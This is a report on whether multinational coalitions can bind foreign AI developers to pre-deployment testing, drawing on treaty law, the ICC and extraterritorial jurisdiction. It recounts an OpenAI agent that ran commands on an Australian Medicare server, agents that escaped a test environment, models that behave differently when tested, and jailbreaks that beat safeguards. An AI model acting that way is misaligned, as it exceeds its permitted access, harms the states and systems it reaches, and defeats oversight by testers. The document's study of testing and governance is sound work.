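# Binding foreign AI developers to multinational pre-deployment testing without their home state's consent

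## What is pre-deployment testing, and why do states want it for models built abroad?

Pre-deployment testing checks an artificial intelligence (AI) model for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards before its developer releases it. Governments care mostly about frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Companies in the United States and China build most of these models, but people and firms almost everywhere use them. In September 2026 the leaders of about 20 countries called for mandatory testing of frontier models, but the United States and China did not join them. If those 20 or so countries wrote a testing agreement, it would be aimed largely at companies under other governments.

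### What a test involves

AI safety institutes, public bodies that evaluate advanced models, have done most government testing so far. The United Kingdom set up the first in 2023 to test new frontier models before and after release. FOX 35 Orlando reported in *Multi-nation agreement seeks cooperation on development of 'frontier' AI tech* that the institute's list of risks ranged from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI completely. In November 2026, the signatories of *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Prime Minister of Canada, singled out a narrower set of risks: misuse in cyberattacks, misuse in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control over increasingly autonomous models.

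How much a test can reveal depends on the access the developer gives testers. At a minimum, testers can send the model prompts and read its answers, much as a paying customer would. This is enough to check how the finished product behaves, but it is a poor way to find out what the model can do, because a model that refuses a question about growing a pathogen may or may not be able to answer it. Testers therefore ask for a version with reduced safeguards, in which the developer has weakened the model's trained tendency to refuse or switched off the filters that screen questions and answers. That version's abilities matter even if no customer sees it, because users find ways around safeguards and thieves may steal the model.

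Testers also want technical documents. A developer's own test results and its descriptions of the model's training and safeguards help outsiders judge whether a score measures what it appears to measure. For example, a high score on biology questions is weak evidence of biological knowledge if the same questions were in the training data.

With this access, testers put questions to the model and compare its answers with those of experts and earlier models. They also give it practical tasks in an isolated computer environment, such as breaking into a deliberately vulnerable server. Specialists try to get the model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. In an early public example, the American and British institutes jointly tested an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from the US company Anthropic, in the autumn of 2024. The test covered biology, cyber operations, software development and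 the strength of the safeguards. Publicly known tricks got past the safeguards in most of the American institute's attempts.

These tests have taken from a few days to several weeks. The developer has usually set the dates, because it took part voluntarily and had a launch planned.

Testing can reveal that a model is able to do something dangerous, but it can rarely rule that out. Other people may later get more out of the same model with better prompts or tools, and some models can detect that they are being tested and behave differently. Tests can also miss rare behaviour. For example, an agent (a model that carries out tasks in many steps, using tools such as a web browser) might do something harmful once in 10,000 runs. If testers run it 500 times and the runs are independent, the chance that they see the behaviour at least once is 1 − 0.9999^500, or about 5 percent. A billion runs of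 the same agent on its developer's own computers would produce the behaviour about 100,000 times.

### Developer, home state and market state

Three parties have a stake in whether a test takes place. One is the developer, which has the model and decides when to release it. Another is the developer's home state, where the company is based and does its main work. That state's officials can enter the company's offices, order its staff to produce documents, forbid exports and cut off foreigners' access to its models. In June 2026 President Donald Trump told Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its advanced models on national security grounds, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* (2026), and the G7 governments began to discuss a "trusted partners" scheme that might get around the restriction.

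The third party is the market state, whose people and firms use the model wherever the developer built it. A market state can make rules for what companies sell on its territory and fine a developer's local subsidiary if there is one, but it cannot send inspectors into a data centre in Texas. A country can be the home state for some models and a market state for others. The United States, for example, is the home state of OpenAI and a market state for Chinese models. If the American government wanted to test a Chinese frontier model before release, it would face the same difficulty that European or African governments face with American ones.

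Market states want a say because a model can cause harm outside its developer's country. A criminal in one country can use a model from a second country to attack a hospital in a third. Even without a criminal involved, an agent with internet access can reach a computer abroad. Lawrence Wong, the prime minister of Singapore, gave this reason for backing international safeguards, saying that "because these risks cross borders, effective safeguards will require international cooperation" (The Straits Times, *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*).

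The economic argument is similar to the one about pollution. The home state gets the tax revenue, jobs and strategic advantage of a fast release, while other countries share the harm from accidents. Left to itself, the home state may well test less than the world as a whole would choose. How much less is hard to say, because accidents hurt the home state too. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, which is also an American company.

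Even so, a foreign government that leaves testing to the home state is relying on that state's priorities as well as its competence. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the G7 leaders in June that democratic governments, not companies like his, should decide how AI is governed. He did not say which democratic governments, which is the main question for a market state.

### An American agent on an Australian server

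A country can be affected by an AI system developed abroad while doing very little itself, as Australia was in 2026. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. In the early hours of 19 June, Australian time, an agent tasked with researching medical spending was running inside OpenAI without the usual safeguards of the company's public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

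There the agent found it could run commands on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read some of the server's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI said its review had found no evidence of access to patient records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said the portal held aggregated statistics and no individual records, as BOL News reported in *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal*.

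The Australian government did not learn of the breach for almost three months. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, after reviewing what the company described as "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that administers the portal, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff opened the message the following afternoon. The prime minister's office and Australia's own AI Safety Institute heard about the breach nine days after the email was sent, according to Information Age.

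Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to Altman about the delay. He also said the investigation would examine why the government's systems had missed the intrusion, Cyprus Mail reported in *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The article suggested this could be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

The damage appears to have been small, and one break-in at a statistics portal is weak evidence about catastrophic risks. It is much better evidence that a model can affect a state without that state having chosen to allow it. Australia is a market state for OpenAI's products, but the agent's access to an Australian server did not depend on anyone in Australia buying or using it.

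The case also exposes a gap in testing before release. OpenAI was running the agent inside the company and had not offered it to the public. A government test in the last weeks before a launch would not have covered what the agent did months earlier, unless the rules also applied to internal use. Incident reporting would have helped more here, and Albanese's government has since backed an international demand for both pre-release testing and incident reporting.

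### The Call for Control

That demand came on 21 September 2026, three days before the Medicare breach became public, as world leaders gathered in New York for the United Nations General Assembly. Norwegian prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre and Finnish president Alexander Stubb launched a one-page statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The signatories noted that AI systems had recently circumvented testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems, and they made a request to each of three audiences.

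They asked companies for transparent safety protocols, "including mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", with enough access for qualified evaluators to assess the risks. They said governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and ensure that countries in every region can draw on trusted evaluation. They also said United Nations members should explore creating an international institution to set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds. Støre compared this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which oversees nuclear safety and non-proliferation, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

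The text uses the word "mandatory" oddly, because it appears in a request to companies, as part of a protocol that each company is to develop for itself. The signatories did not say which state would impose the duty or what would follow a refusal, and they left "sufficient access" undefined. CNA, in *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards*, connected that phrase with a proposal from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to give independent evaluators access like an employee's, which would go far beyond a few weeks of access through an interface.

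Twenty-two people signed at the launch. They spoke for 20 countries and the European Commission, since Finland's president and prime minister both put their names down:

| Region | Signatories at launch |
|---|---|
| Nordic and Baltic states | Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Iceland, Latvia, Norway |
| Rest of Europe | European Commission, Germany, Ireland, Moldova, the Netherlands, Spain |
| Middle East and Central Asia | Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates |
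| Africa | Kenya, South Africa |
| Asia-Pacific and North America | Australia, Canada, Singapore |

The statement remained open to other leaders. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries. Either one more had joined or Finland was counted twice because it had two signatories. She also pointed out that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed.

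The United States and China, the two most important absentees, have different reasons to stay away. The US government rejects global control of AI outright. China's ambassador to the United Nations, Fu Cong, spoke in the same week in favour of a "consensus-based global governance framework", as The Irish Times reported in *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). If China objects at all, it may object more to the forum and its other members than to oversight itself. For now, the home states of most frontier developers are outside any coalition (the group of states that would join a testing agreement).

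The Call is not binding. Hindustan Times (2026) pointed out that it creates no agency, capability thresholds or testing regime, all of which governments would have to negotiate. Matthias Spielkamp, who heads the Berlin civil rights organisation AlgorithmWatch, considers such negotiations a waste of time. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he argued that a worldwide agreement would take years while companies carried on undisturbed, and that the European Union and the US government could restrain them now by enforcing existing European legislation and laws against computer intrusion. He has a point about speed, but his remedy relies partly on the US government and partly on European law, which Kenya and Singapore cannot enforce.

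Governments have taken some further steps since September, but the clearest are also statements of intent, and none of the steps obliges a developer to hand over a model. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly on 27 September that states should explore a UN framework convention on AI safeguards, modelled on the one for climate change. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, has said that he wants to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming G20 presidency. France, which had not signed the Call at its launch, joined five of the signatory countries and ten companies in the Paris declaration of 9 November. Three days later, British and Norwegian ministers agreed to explore closer work between their countries' testing bodies, including sharing good practice in evaluation, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement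 of intent on Artificial Intelligence*.

### Legal duty and actual compliance

If the signatories agreed on a treaty that required a test before every release, two questions would arise about a company such as OpenAI. Discussions often conflate them. The first is whether the company has a legal duty to submit its model, and under whose law. The second is whether anyone can get it to do so in practice.

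A state might impose a valid testing duty on a foreign developer, but a developer with no office, staff or bank account within the state's reach could ignore the fine. A developer under no duty might still hand over its model because it wants to keep selling in a large market, or because its customers ask for an independent test. Anthropic, for example, voluntarily agreed to let the British and American institutes test Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. Voluntary testing can work well for years, but it gives a government nothing to enforce when a test would delay a launch and the company does not want to wait.

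## Can a treaty bind a company whose home state has not joined?

A testing treaty would bind only the states that joined it, with narrow exceptions. If the United States and China stayed out, neither government would owe the members anything under it, and a company such as OpenAI would have no duty from the treaty alone. The members could still use the powers each already has on its own territory, alone or together. The International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries individuals for atrocities, relies on that argument when it pursues citizens of countries that never joined it. The United States rejects the argument and has imposed sanctions on the court.

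### The rule on non-parties

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) contains the main rules on treaties. Under article 34, a treaty gives a third state (one that is not a party to it) neither duties nor rights unless that state agrees. Without this rule, any two governments could impose duties on a third. *Article 34*, a chapter in an academic commentary on the Convention, traces the rule to the sovereignty and independence of states.

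The United States signed the Convention but never ratified it. American officials still accept much of it as customary law, the unwritten law that comes from what states do and binds them without a treaty. China joined in 1997. Neither country is likely to dispute article 34, which would protect both of them here.

If Norway, Kenya and Singapore agreed that every frontier model must pass a test before its release anywhere in the world, the American government would have no duty to make OpenAI comply. It would not breach the treaty even by telling the company to ignore it. This would remain true if 100 more countries joined without the United States, because article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties has no exception for treaties that many states have joined.

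A testing treaty would bind states rather than companies, because its parties would be states and article 26 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties makes a treaty binding on its parties. To change how businesses behave, states normally promise one another to pass or apply suitable national laws. Norway, for example, would ratify the testing treaty, its parliament would pass a testing act, and a Norwegian regulator would enforce the act against companies. If Norway ratified the treaty but failed to pass or enforce the act, article 27 would prevent it from using its own law as an excuse, but the other members' complaint would be against Norway and not against OpenAI.

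Some constitutions let courts apply certain treaty provisions without separate legislation, but only within that country. The European Union's founding treaties go further by letting it make laws that bind companies directly, but they too apply only to member states.

A treaty normally binds a developer through its home state's national law, which would not impose the treaty's duties if that state has not joined. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed AI treaty proposals made since 2023 and recommended a treaty for models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. A network of AI safety institutes would oversee audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. In a summary of the paper, *New AI safety treaty paper out*, they added that the treaty would need to include the United States and China to be effective.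 The network would need American consent, both legally and in practice, to pause training in Texas.

### Written acceptance, custom and the Security Council

The Vienna Convention lets a state accept a single duty under a treaty without joining it. Under article 35, the treaty's members must intend a provision to create the duty, and the non-party must expressly accept it in writing. The United States could, for example, accept one article on pre-deployment testing without joining or funding any new institution. That might be easier to defend at home than full membership.

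Accepting the duty without joining the treaty still requires consent, which only the state can give. Anthropic's agreement to let the British institute test a model in 2024 did not commit the US government to anything. A wary government also has a reason to hesitate, because once the duty exists, article 37 requires the consent of both the members and the non-party to revoke or change it, unless they had agreed otherwise.

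Non-parties can acquire rights more easily than duties. Under article 36, the law presumes that a non-party assents to a right that a treaty offers it, and a state that uses the right must meet its conditions. A coalition could therefore offer home states access to its incident reports on condition that they share their own test results. The United States could avoid the condition by not asking for the reports.

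Article 38 also leaves open the possibility that a treaty rule becomes binding on non-parties as customary law. This takes general and consistent practice by states, along with a belief among them that the law requires it. In 1969 the International Court of Justice, the UN court for disputes between states, refused to hold West Germany to a method for dividing the North Sea bed from a treaty it had signed but not ratified. Denmark and the Netherlands wanted to use that method, but the court required extensive and almost uniform practice, including by the states whose interests the rule specially affected.

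For frontier AI, those states are the United States and China. Government testing is only a few years old. Most developers took part voluntarily, so their participation is poor evidence that anyone thought international law required it. A state can also usually stay exempt from a custom if it objects consistently while the custom is forming.

An older customary rule may be more useful. A state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states. Australia might argue that this obliges the United States to take reasonable care over what agents in American data centres do abroad. But that duty would fall far short of requiring the United States to let a foreign institute test a particular model before its launch.

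The United Nations Security Council can impose duties on states that have not agreed to them individually, because all UN members have already agreed, under article 25 of the UN Charter, to carry out the Council's decisions. The Council has occasionally used this power to make something close to worldwide legislation. Resolution 1373, adopted less than three weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, required every state to criminalise the financing of terrorism and freeze terrorists' assets. A treaty with similar duties already existed, but only a handful of states had ratified it. Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, required every state to adopt and enforce laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state groups.

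A resolution on the same pattern could oblige every state, including the United States and China, to pass laws making its developers submit to testing. But such a resolution needs nine of the Council's 15 votes and fails if any of the five permanent members votes against it. The United States and China are both permanent members, so each could veto a rule it did not want for its own developers, including one proposed by the other.

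Resolutions 1373 and 1540 passed unanimously because the permanent members all regarded terrorists as a threat. An AI catastrophe might produce similar agreement, and a permanent member that disliked the result could abstain without blocking it. Without such agreement, the Council cannot bind the home states until they stop objecting. Resolution 1540 does not already cover the matter. It requires states to control technology that could help someone make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, but only if the technology is covered by existing international arrangements or is on a national control list, and each state writes its own list.

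### Using members' own powers together

A coalition has a better argument, based on a state's ordinary power over its own territory. A Norwegian court can try a French tourist for a robbery in Oslo without asking France, and Norwegian regulators can keep a French medicine off the market until they have seen the trial results. If Norway may do this itself, it may presumably ask an international body to do it on Norway's behalf. Several states can then give the same body the same task. The arrangement is consistent with article 34 because France acquires no new duty, and a French company faces only a rule that Norway could have applied to it anyway.

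Lawyers call this delegation. *The Delegation Theory and the International Criminal Court's Jurisdiction*, an article in a student law journal, describes it as the mainstream explanation of the ICC's authority. Under this theory, the court has only the powers its members gave it, and states cannot give away powers they lack.

Under this argument, Norway, Kenya and Singapore could each require a test before a frontier model goes on sale in their country. They could then set up a joint institute, send every model there and agree to follow its findings. An American developer's model would go through one test instead of three.

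The argument is weakest where it assumes that authority stays the same when states hand it to an international body. A government may accept a Norwegian regulator judging one of its companies but object to a multinational institution doing so if it has no vote in that institution. The United States has objected to the International Criminal Court on similar grounds for more than 20 years.

### The International Criminal Court

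States adopted the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, in 1998, and the court now has 125 members. Under article 12, it can try members' nationals for crimes committed anywhere, and anyone for crimes committed on a member's territory (Reuters, *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions*, 2026). The court could therefore try an American soldier accused of a war crime in a member country, even though the United States never joined.

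Marc Weller, in EJIL: Talk!'s *The US Sanctions Against the ICC* (2026), connects the American objection to the ICC with the old principle that no international body may rule on whether a state has obeyed the law without that state's consent. A verdict on a soldier who carried out official policy can amount to a verdict on that policy. Madeline Morris criticised the court's claim over non-parties in 2001. Sadat (2024), in *The Conferred Jurisdiction of the International Criminal Court*, cites her article for what was long the official US position, that the law of treaties does not allow members to delegate authority over non-parties' nationals.

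Michael Scharf, another American law professor, replied in the same year that a court like the ICC doesn't need a precedent permitting it, and that the critics have to find a rule prohibiting it. He relied partly on a 1927 judgment in which the world court of the day allowed Turkey to try a French officer after a collision at sea. In 2003, Dapo Akande also defended the ICC's authority, appealing to the right of states to act collectively for the international community. Weller argues more briefly that any state may already try a foreigner for genocide or grave war crimes, wherever they took place, so states should be able to assign that power to a common court.

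The court's prosecutors have also relied on delegation, according to a submission by British barristers on the court's authority over nationals of non-parties (9BR Chambers, 2019). Monique Cormier's book *The Jurisdiction of the International Criminal Court over Nationals of Non-States Parties* supports their position in almost all situations, based on delegated territorial powers and the consent that states imply by joining the United Nations. Sekulow and Ash (2020), however, try to refute Akande's arguments in *The Issue of ICC Jurisdiction Over Nationals of Non-Consenting, Non-Party States*.

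Sadat, who supports the International Criminal Court, thinks the delegation theory understates its authority. In her view, states create international courts to do things that national courts cannot, such as settling disputes between governments, so a court's powers need not match those of any member. Some governments have argued that Palestine could not give the court authority over Israelis because Palestine itself has no such authority under the Oslo Accords. This argument carries some weight if the court has only the powers its members delegate to it, but much less under Sadat's theory.

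The court's judges have sometimes relied on more than delegation to justify its authority. In 2018 they considered the expulsion of the Rohingya minority from Myanmar, a non-party, into Bangladesh, a member. They held that the court could act because part of the crime of deportation took place in Bangladesh when the victims crossed the border. They also argued that 120 founding states could create an institution with "objective personality", one that can exercise its powers in the common interest of all states. They compared the court with the United Nations, which a majority of states had founded. Weller calls this "somewhat daring", since founding the court was not on the scale of the 1945 settlement. The reasoning about the border is more modest and more useful to a market state.

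For crimes on members' territory, the court's defenders have the better argument. The member could normally try the soldier in its own courts, and a fair trial in The Hague does not seem to wrong the United States any more than that would. The objection is stronger when a case depends on a government's own decisions. The members seem to have recognised this when they agreed the rules on the crime of aggression, which is about starting a war. They excluded non-members' nationals from the court's jurisdiction over that crime, unless the Security Council refers the case.

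The court came closest to applying this argument to Americans in the case of Afghanistan, a member since 2003. In 2020 its appeals judges authorised an investigation into alleged torture by US forces and the Central Intelligence Agency, as well as crimes by the Taliban and Afghan forces. The first Trump administration responded by sanctioning the prosecutor, and President Joe Biden lifted the sanctions in 2021. Later that year a new prosecutor said he would concentrate on the Taliban and Islamic State.

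Accounts differ on whether the court has closed the American part. Outlook India's *US Imposes Sanctions On ICC* (2026) reports that it has. Al Bayan's *روبيو يتحدى الجنائية الدولية* (November 2026) reports that the court describes it as "not a priority", which fits the prosecutor's 2021 decision better.

### US sanctions on the court

The second Trump administration went much further than the first. Trump signed an order authorising sanctions in February 2025, after the International Criminal Court issued warrants for Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu and his former defence minister. By December the administration had sanctioned 11 of the court's judges and prosecutors. Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused the two most recently sanctioned judges of helping to pursue Israelis "without Israel's consent", according to Common Dreams' *ICC Slams New US Sanctions on Judges as 'Flagrant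 Attack'* (2025).

In August 2026 the US administration sanctioned the International Criminal Court's president, Tomoko Akane, and a senior trial lawyer. That brought the number of people sanctioned to 13, including nine of the court's 18 judges, according to Associated Press' *ICC slams US decision to sanction the court's president* (2026). Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge sanctioned a year earlier, had lost the use of her credit cards.

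The US then extended its campaign from individuals to the court itself and its members. On 22 September Trump called on every member to withdraw (Anderson 2026, *The US campaign against the ICC is heating up*). On 9 October Rubio announced sanctions on the whole court, saying, "Either the ICC will end its threats, or we will end the ICC." The Treasury issued four licences for limited dealings, including software and pension payments, according to Outlook India. The main restrictions, which would punish companies and individuals that provide services to the court, take effect on 7 April 2027.

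US sanctions on the International Criminal Court can lead even foreign banks and other companies to stop doing business with the court, for fear of losing access to the American banking system, as Human Rights Watch's *US Sanctions on ICC Put Global Justice at Risk* (2026) explains. Infokava's *ICC under US sanctions* (2026) reports that the court has replaced Microsoft products with open-source software, ended its contract with a French insurance company and paid some of its staff's 2026 wages early. A joint testing institute that used American cloud services and banks would be open to the same pressure.

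Rubio has repeatedly raised the issue of consent. In a speech on 13 November, he called the ICC a "fake court" that claims authority over countries that never accepted it, according to JNS's *Rubio calls ICC a 'fake court,' warns against enforcing rulings on Americans* (2026). That same month, the leaders of China, Russia and the United States adopted a declaration that expressed concern for state consent and the immunity of officials, according to Human Rights Watch's *ICC* (2026). The declaration was about courts, not AI, but it puts the home states of most frontier developers on record in favour of state consent, a principle that a testing coalition would have to work around.

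The sanctions have not settled the legal question. Three of the court's judges sued Trump and his administration in June, according to Axadle's *US Announces Sanctions Against International Criminal Court President and Lawyer*, and Human Rights Watch and three other groups filed their own case in August. The pressure has had some political effect. Infokava reported that seven countries announced their withdrawal from the court within a year, although American pressure may not explain every case.

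When the members met in The Hague on 30 November, the United States wanted a complete exemption for non-members' nationals and leaders, according to Hürriyet's *Trump'tan UCM'ye yetki baskısı*. Diplomats told Reuters that members were unlikely to agree to blanket immunity. The members were discussing smaller concessions, such as clearer rules on sitting heads of state and an exemption for troops on international missions. Changing the Rome Statute would require approval by two-thirds of the members and then ratification, and a vote could come in December 2027 at the earliest. As of early December 2026, the members had kept article 12 but had not found a way to stop the sanctions.

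### What the argument allows for AI testing

The delegation argument gives a coalition a sound basis for jointly testing an AI model before it goes on sale in its members' territory. It gives much weaker support for any action the members take inside the United States or China.

| Measure | Would the members' pooled powers cover it? |
|---|---|
| One joint test before a model goes on sale in any member state | Yes, because each member could require a test at home |
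| A sales ban in every member state after a refusal or a failed test | Yes, if each member's law provides for it |
| A test of a model in internal use abroad | Uncertain; it depends on how far a member's own law can reach |
| Inspectors in an American or Chinese data centre | No, unless the home state consents |
| A duty on the home state to make its developers cooperate | No, unless the home state accepts it in writing |

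Each new member enlarges the market that a developer cannot enter without a test. But it does not give the coalition authority to inspect a data centre in Texas, because states that individually lack that authority do not gain it by acting together.

The coalition could not use the more ambitious arguments for the ICC. Sadat limits her theory to crimes under international law, and the right of every state to try foreigners for acts committed abroad also concerns atrocities. Verfassungsblog's *Why the International Criminal Court's Jurisdiction Doctrinally Attaches* (2024) rejects what it calls the "treaty-based objection" to the court because the Rome Statute, unlike an agreement on tariffs and trade, protects the international order itself. A testing treaty would be much more like the trade agreement. Releasing an untested model is not an international crime. Someone who believes that frontier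 models threaten humanity may think the comparison with trade understates the danger, but states would still have to agree to make such a release a crime before the coalition could use these arguments.

Testing is easier to justify than ICC jurisdiction in another respect. The ICC claims the right to imprison a non-party's soldiers and leaders, whereas a testing institute would examine a product that a private company wants to sell abroad. Governments already require similar examination of foreign medicines and aircraft. A company that disliked the test could stay out of the market, but an accused soldier has no such choice. The contrast would be weaker if the developer also supplied the same model to the American military, because the US government could then say that foreigners were examining its defences.

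The Medicare breach falls in between. An agent that runs commands on an Australian server acts in Australia, even if its developer and its computers are in the United States. By the reasoning of the Myanmar case, Australia would have a good claim to investigate the intrusion and apply its own law. A duty to test the agent months earlier is harder to justify, because nothing had happened in Australia then.

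Even with legal authority, the coalition would depend on others to enforce it, as the ICC does. Akane told the UN General Assembly in November that the court cannot carry out arrest warrants without states' cooperation, and that the warrants for the two Israelis were still outstanding, according to Yeni Şafak's *ICC chief says US sanctions seek to 'obstruct course of justice'*. The court could open the trial of Rodrigo Duterte, the former Philippine president, on 30 November only because the Philippine authorities had arrested him and sent him to The Hague. A coalition would need less help to ban sales, since its members control their own markets. But it would need the developer's help to run the test, because only the developer can supply a version of the model with reduced safeguards, and the home state could forbid the developer to hand it over.

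## How far may member states' own laws reach a developer abroad?

A coalition that pools its members' powers can do no more than those members already can, so its reach depends on what a state such as Norway or Kenya could do alone about an American developer. International law lets a state make rules for a foreign company if the state has a real connection with what the company does. Lawyers call this power jurisdiction to prescribe. The power to compel obedience, called jurisdiction to enforce, is much more limited, because a state may not send police, inspectors or bailiffs into another country without that country's consent.

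### The Lotus judgment

The distinction is usually traced to the 1927 judgment that Scharf used in defence of the ICC. In August 1926 a French steamer, the *Lotus*, collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas, and eight Turkish people died. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, Turkey prosecuted the French officer who had been on watch. France argued that Turkey needed a rule of international law permitting the prosecution, while Turkey argued that it could prosecute because no rule forbade it. The judges of the Permanent Court of International Justice split six to six, and their president's casting vote decided the case for Turkey.

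The court held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless some rule permits it. But it found that states have wide discretion to apply their laws at home to events abroad, unless a rule prohibits it. Turkey had acted within its own territory because it arrested the officer in a Turkish port. A market state does much the same when it fines a developer's local subsidiary for something engineers did in California.

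Few governments would now justify regulating conduct abroad solely on the ground that no rule prohibits it. They normally point to a recognised connection with the conduct, and the American Law Institute's 2018 restatement of US foreign relations law treats a genuine connection as a requirement of customary law. States also changed the rule for collisions through a 1958 treaty on the high seas, which allows only the ship's flag state or the officer's own state to prosecute.

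### Territory, effects and protection

A developer's home state has the easiest claim to regulate it, because the company is its national and works in its territory. A market state usually has to base its claim on territory alone. It may regulate what happens inside its borders, including acts that begin abroad and finish there, such as a shot fired across a frontier. The *Lotus* judges treated the Turkish ship as Turkish territory, so in their view the offence had partly taken place in Turkey. The same reasoning supports Australia's claim over the Medicare breach.

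States also claim authority over conduct entirely abroad that has effects at home. Most examples come from competition law, because companies can fix prices in a country from outside it. In *Hartford Fire Insurance v. California* (1993), plaintiffs accused London reinsurers, which insure other insurers, of conspiring to restrict the cover available in the United States. The reinsurers replied, with the British government's support, that British law allowed what they had done. The US Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that American law applied to foreign conduct that was meant to have, and did have, a substantial effect in the United States.

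The majority saw no true conflict of laws, because the reinsurers could have obeyed both countries' laws. On that reasoning, an American developer could not refuse a Norwegian test just because American law does not require one. The developer would have a better argument if American law forbade the test, as a blocking statute might.

Merger control is closer to pre-deployment testing, because the authorities act before any harm occurs. In 1996 the European Commission stopped the South African company Gencor and the British company Lonrho from merging their platinum businesses. The mines were in South Africa, whose competition authority had raised no objection. An EU court upheld the Commission's jurisdiction in 1999 because the merger would foreseeably have an immediate and substantial effect in Europe. The European Court of Justice confirmed this test in 2017 and held that even Intel's arrangements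 over chips delivered in China met it, because they were part of a wider strategy against a rival that also sold in Europe.

A frontier model's launch in Europe would probably pass that test, but the start of a training run in Texas probably would not, since the developer might abandon the model or sell it only in the United States. Competition authorities can also predict harm from market shares, whereas estimates of catastrophic misuse are based on much less experience. A government could answer that pre-deployment testing interferes less than blocking a merger does, and that it is meant to reduce this uncertainty.

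Finally, a state may punish foreigners for acts abroad that threaten its essential interests, such as spying on it or counterfeiting its currency. Extending this power to an untested model that could help disable the state's power grid would be a stretch, because spies and counterfeiters target a particular state, while a model's release creates similar risks in many countries at once. If those risks were enough, almost 200 states could each claim the right to approve a training run in Texas. The argument would be stronger against a developer that knew its AI agents were attacking a state's systems and let them continue.

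Even when a state or the EU has a good connection, its courts may limit how far its law applies. In 2016 CNIL, the French data protection authority, fined Google €100,000 for refusing to remove certain search results worldwide. The European Court of Justice decided in 2019 that EU law required Google to remove the results only from its versions for member states, and to discourage European users from getting around the removal. The court noted that other countries balance privacy against access to information differently. It was interpreting EU legislation, not setting a limit in international law, and it left national authorities free to order worldwide removal in suitable cases. A coalition that took the same approach would keep an untested model from users in its member states but would not restrict what the developer offered elsewhere.

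### Three ways to word a testing rule

Lawmakers who want the same model tested can write rules with very different legal foundations:

| Wording | What triggers the duty | A market state's best basis | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No one may train this model untested" | Training anywhere in the world | Effects or protection | Training abroad may have no effect in the market state |
| "No one may offer it here untested" | An offer to users in the market state | Territory | Leaves out internal use and sales elsewhere |
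| "Anyone whose model harms us is liable" | Harm in the market state | Territory or effects | Applies only after the harm |

A ban on untested training is the most ambitious rule and the hardest for a market state to justify. Norway, for example, would be regulating how American engineers in America develop a model that Norwegians might never use. The American government could pass the same rule without difficulty because the work takes place on its own territory.

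Norway regulates its own market when it makes a rule about offers, as it does for medicines. Deciding what counts as an offer is difficult because people can open most websites from almost anywhere. Regulators look for links to the local market, such as local customers, prices in the local currency or a large local audience. The EU AI Act also relies on such links: a developer can come under it by placing a model on the EU market, or because people in the EU use a system's output (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025, *Red Teaming AI Policy*).

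A liability rule would also cover harm from internal use, such as the Medicare breach. It would not require testing, but a developer that expected to pay for accidents would have a reason to arrange it. That incentive is weakest for catastrophes, because the damage could exceed everything the company owns. Victims of a smaller accident might also be unable to prove which model caused it, which would weaken the incentive too.

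Lawmakers could extend the rule about offers to cover what a developer does before the offer. Norway, for example, could forbid the sale of any model that its developer had used internally before an approved institute examined it. The duty would still depend on a sale in Norway, and a developer could avoid it by not selling there. In 2011 the European Court of Justice accepted similar reasoning when it let the EU charge airlines for emissions outside Europe on flights using EU airports. A home state would reasonably object that, with enough conditions of this kind, Norway would in effect be regulating training.

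### American rules for conduct abroad

The United States makes rules of this kind itself. Under its foreign direct product rule, a chip made outside the country may need an American export licence if its maker used certain American technology, software or equipment. In 2020 the US government extended the rule to chips made for the Chinese company Huawei. Taiwan's TSMC, the largest contract chip maker, depended on American equipment and stopped supplying Huawei that September. In October 2022 the government extended the rule again, to advanced chips and supercomputers in China.

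The legal basis for the American rule restricting sales from Taiwan to China is disputed. International law clearly lets a state regulate its nationals, but it is much less clear that a state may regulate a Taiwanese factory's sales because the factory uses that state's machine tools. American officials can appeal to national security and describe the rule as a condition on the use of American technology. But the United States would struggle to object in principle when Norway regulates what OpenAI sells to Norwegians, because its own rule reaches sales between two foreign countries. The United States does not lose any legal rights by being inconsistent, but its rule gives other governments a useful precedent.

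TSMC complied because it needed to keep buying American equipment, so the US government did not have to send anyone to Taiwan. If a market state has a valid rule but nothing the developer needs, it would have to collect its fines some other way.

### Why courts do not collect foreign fines

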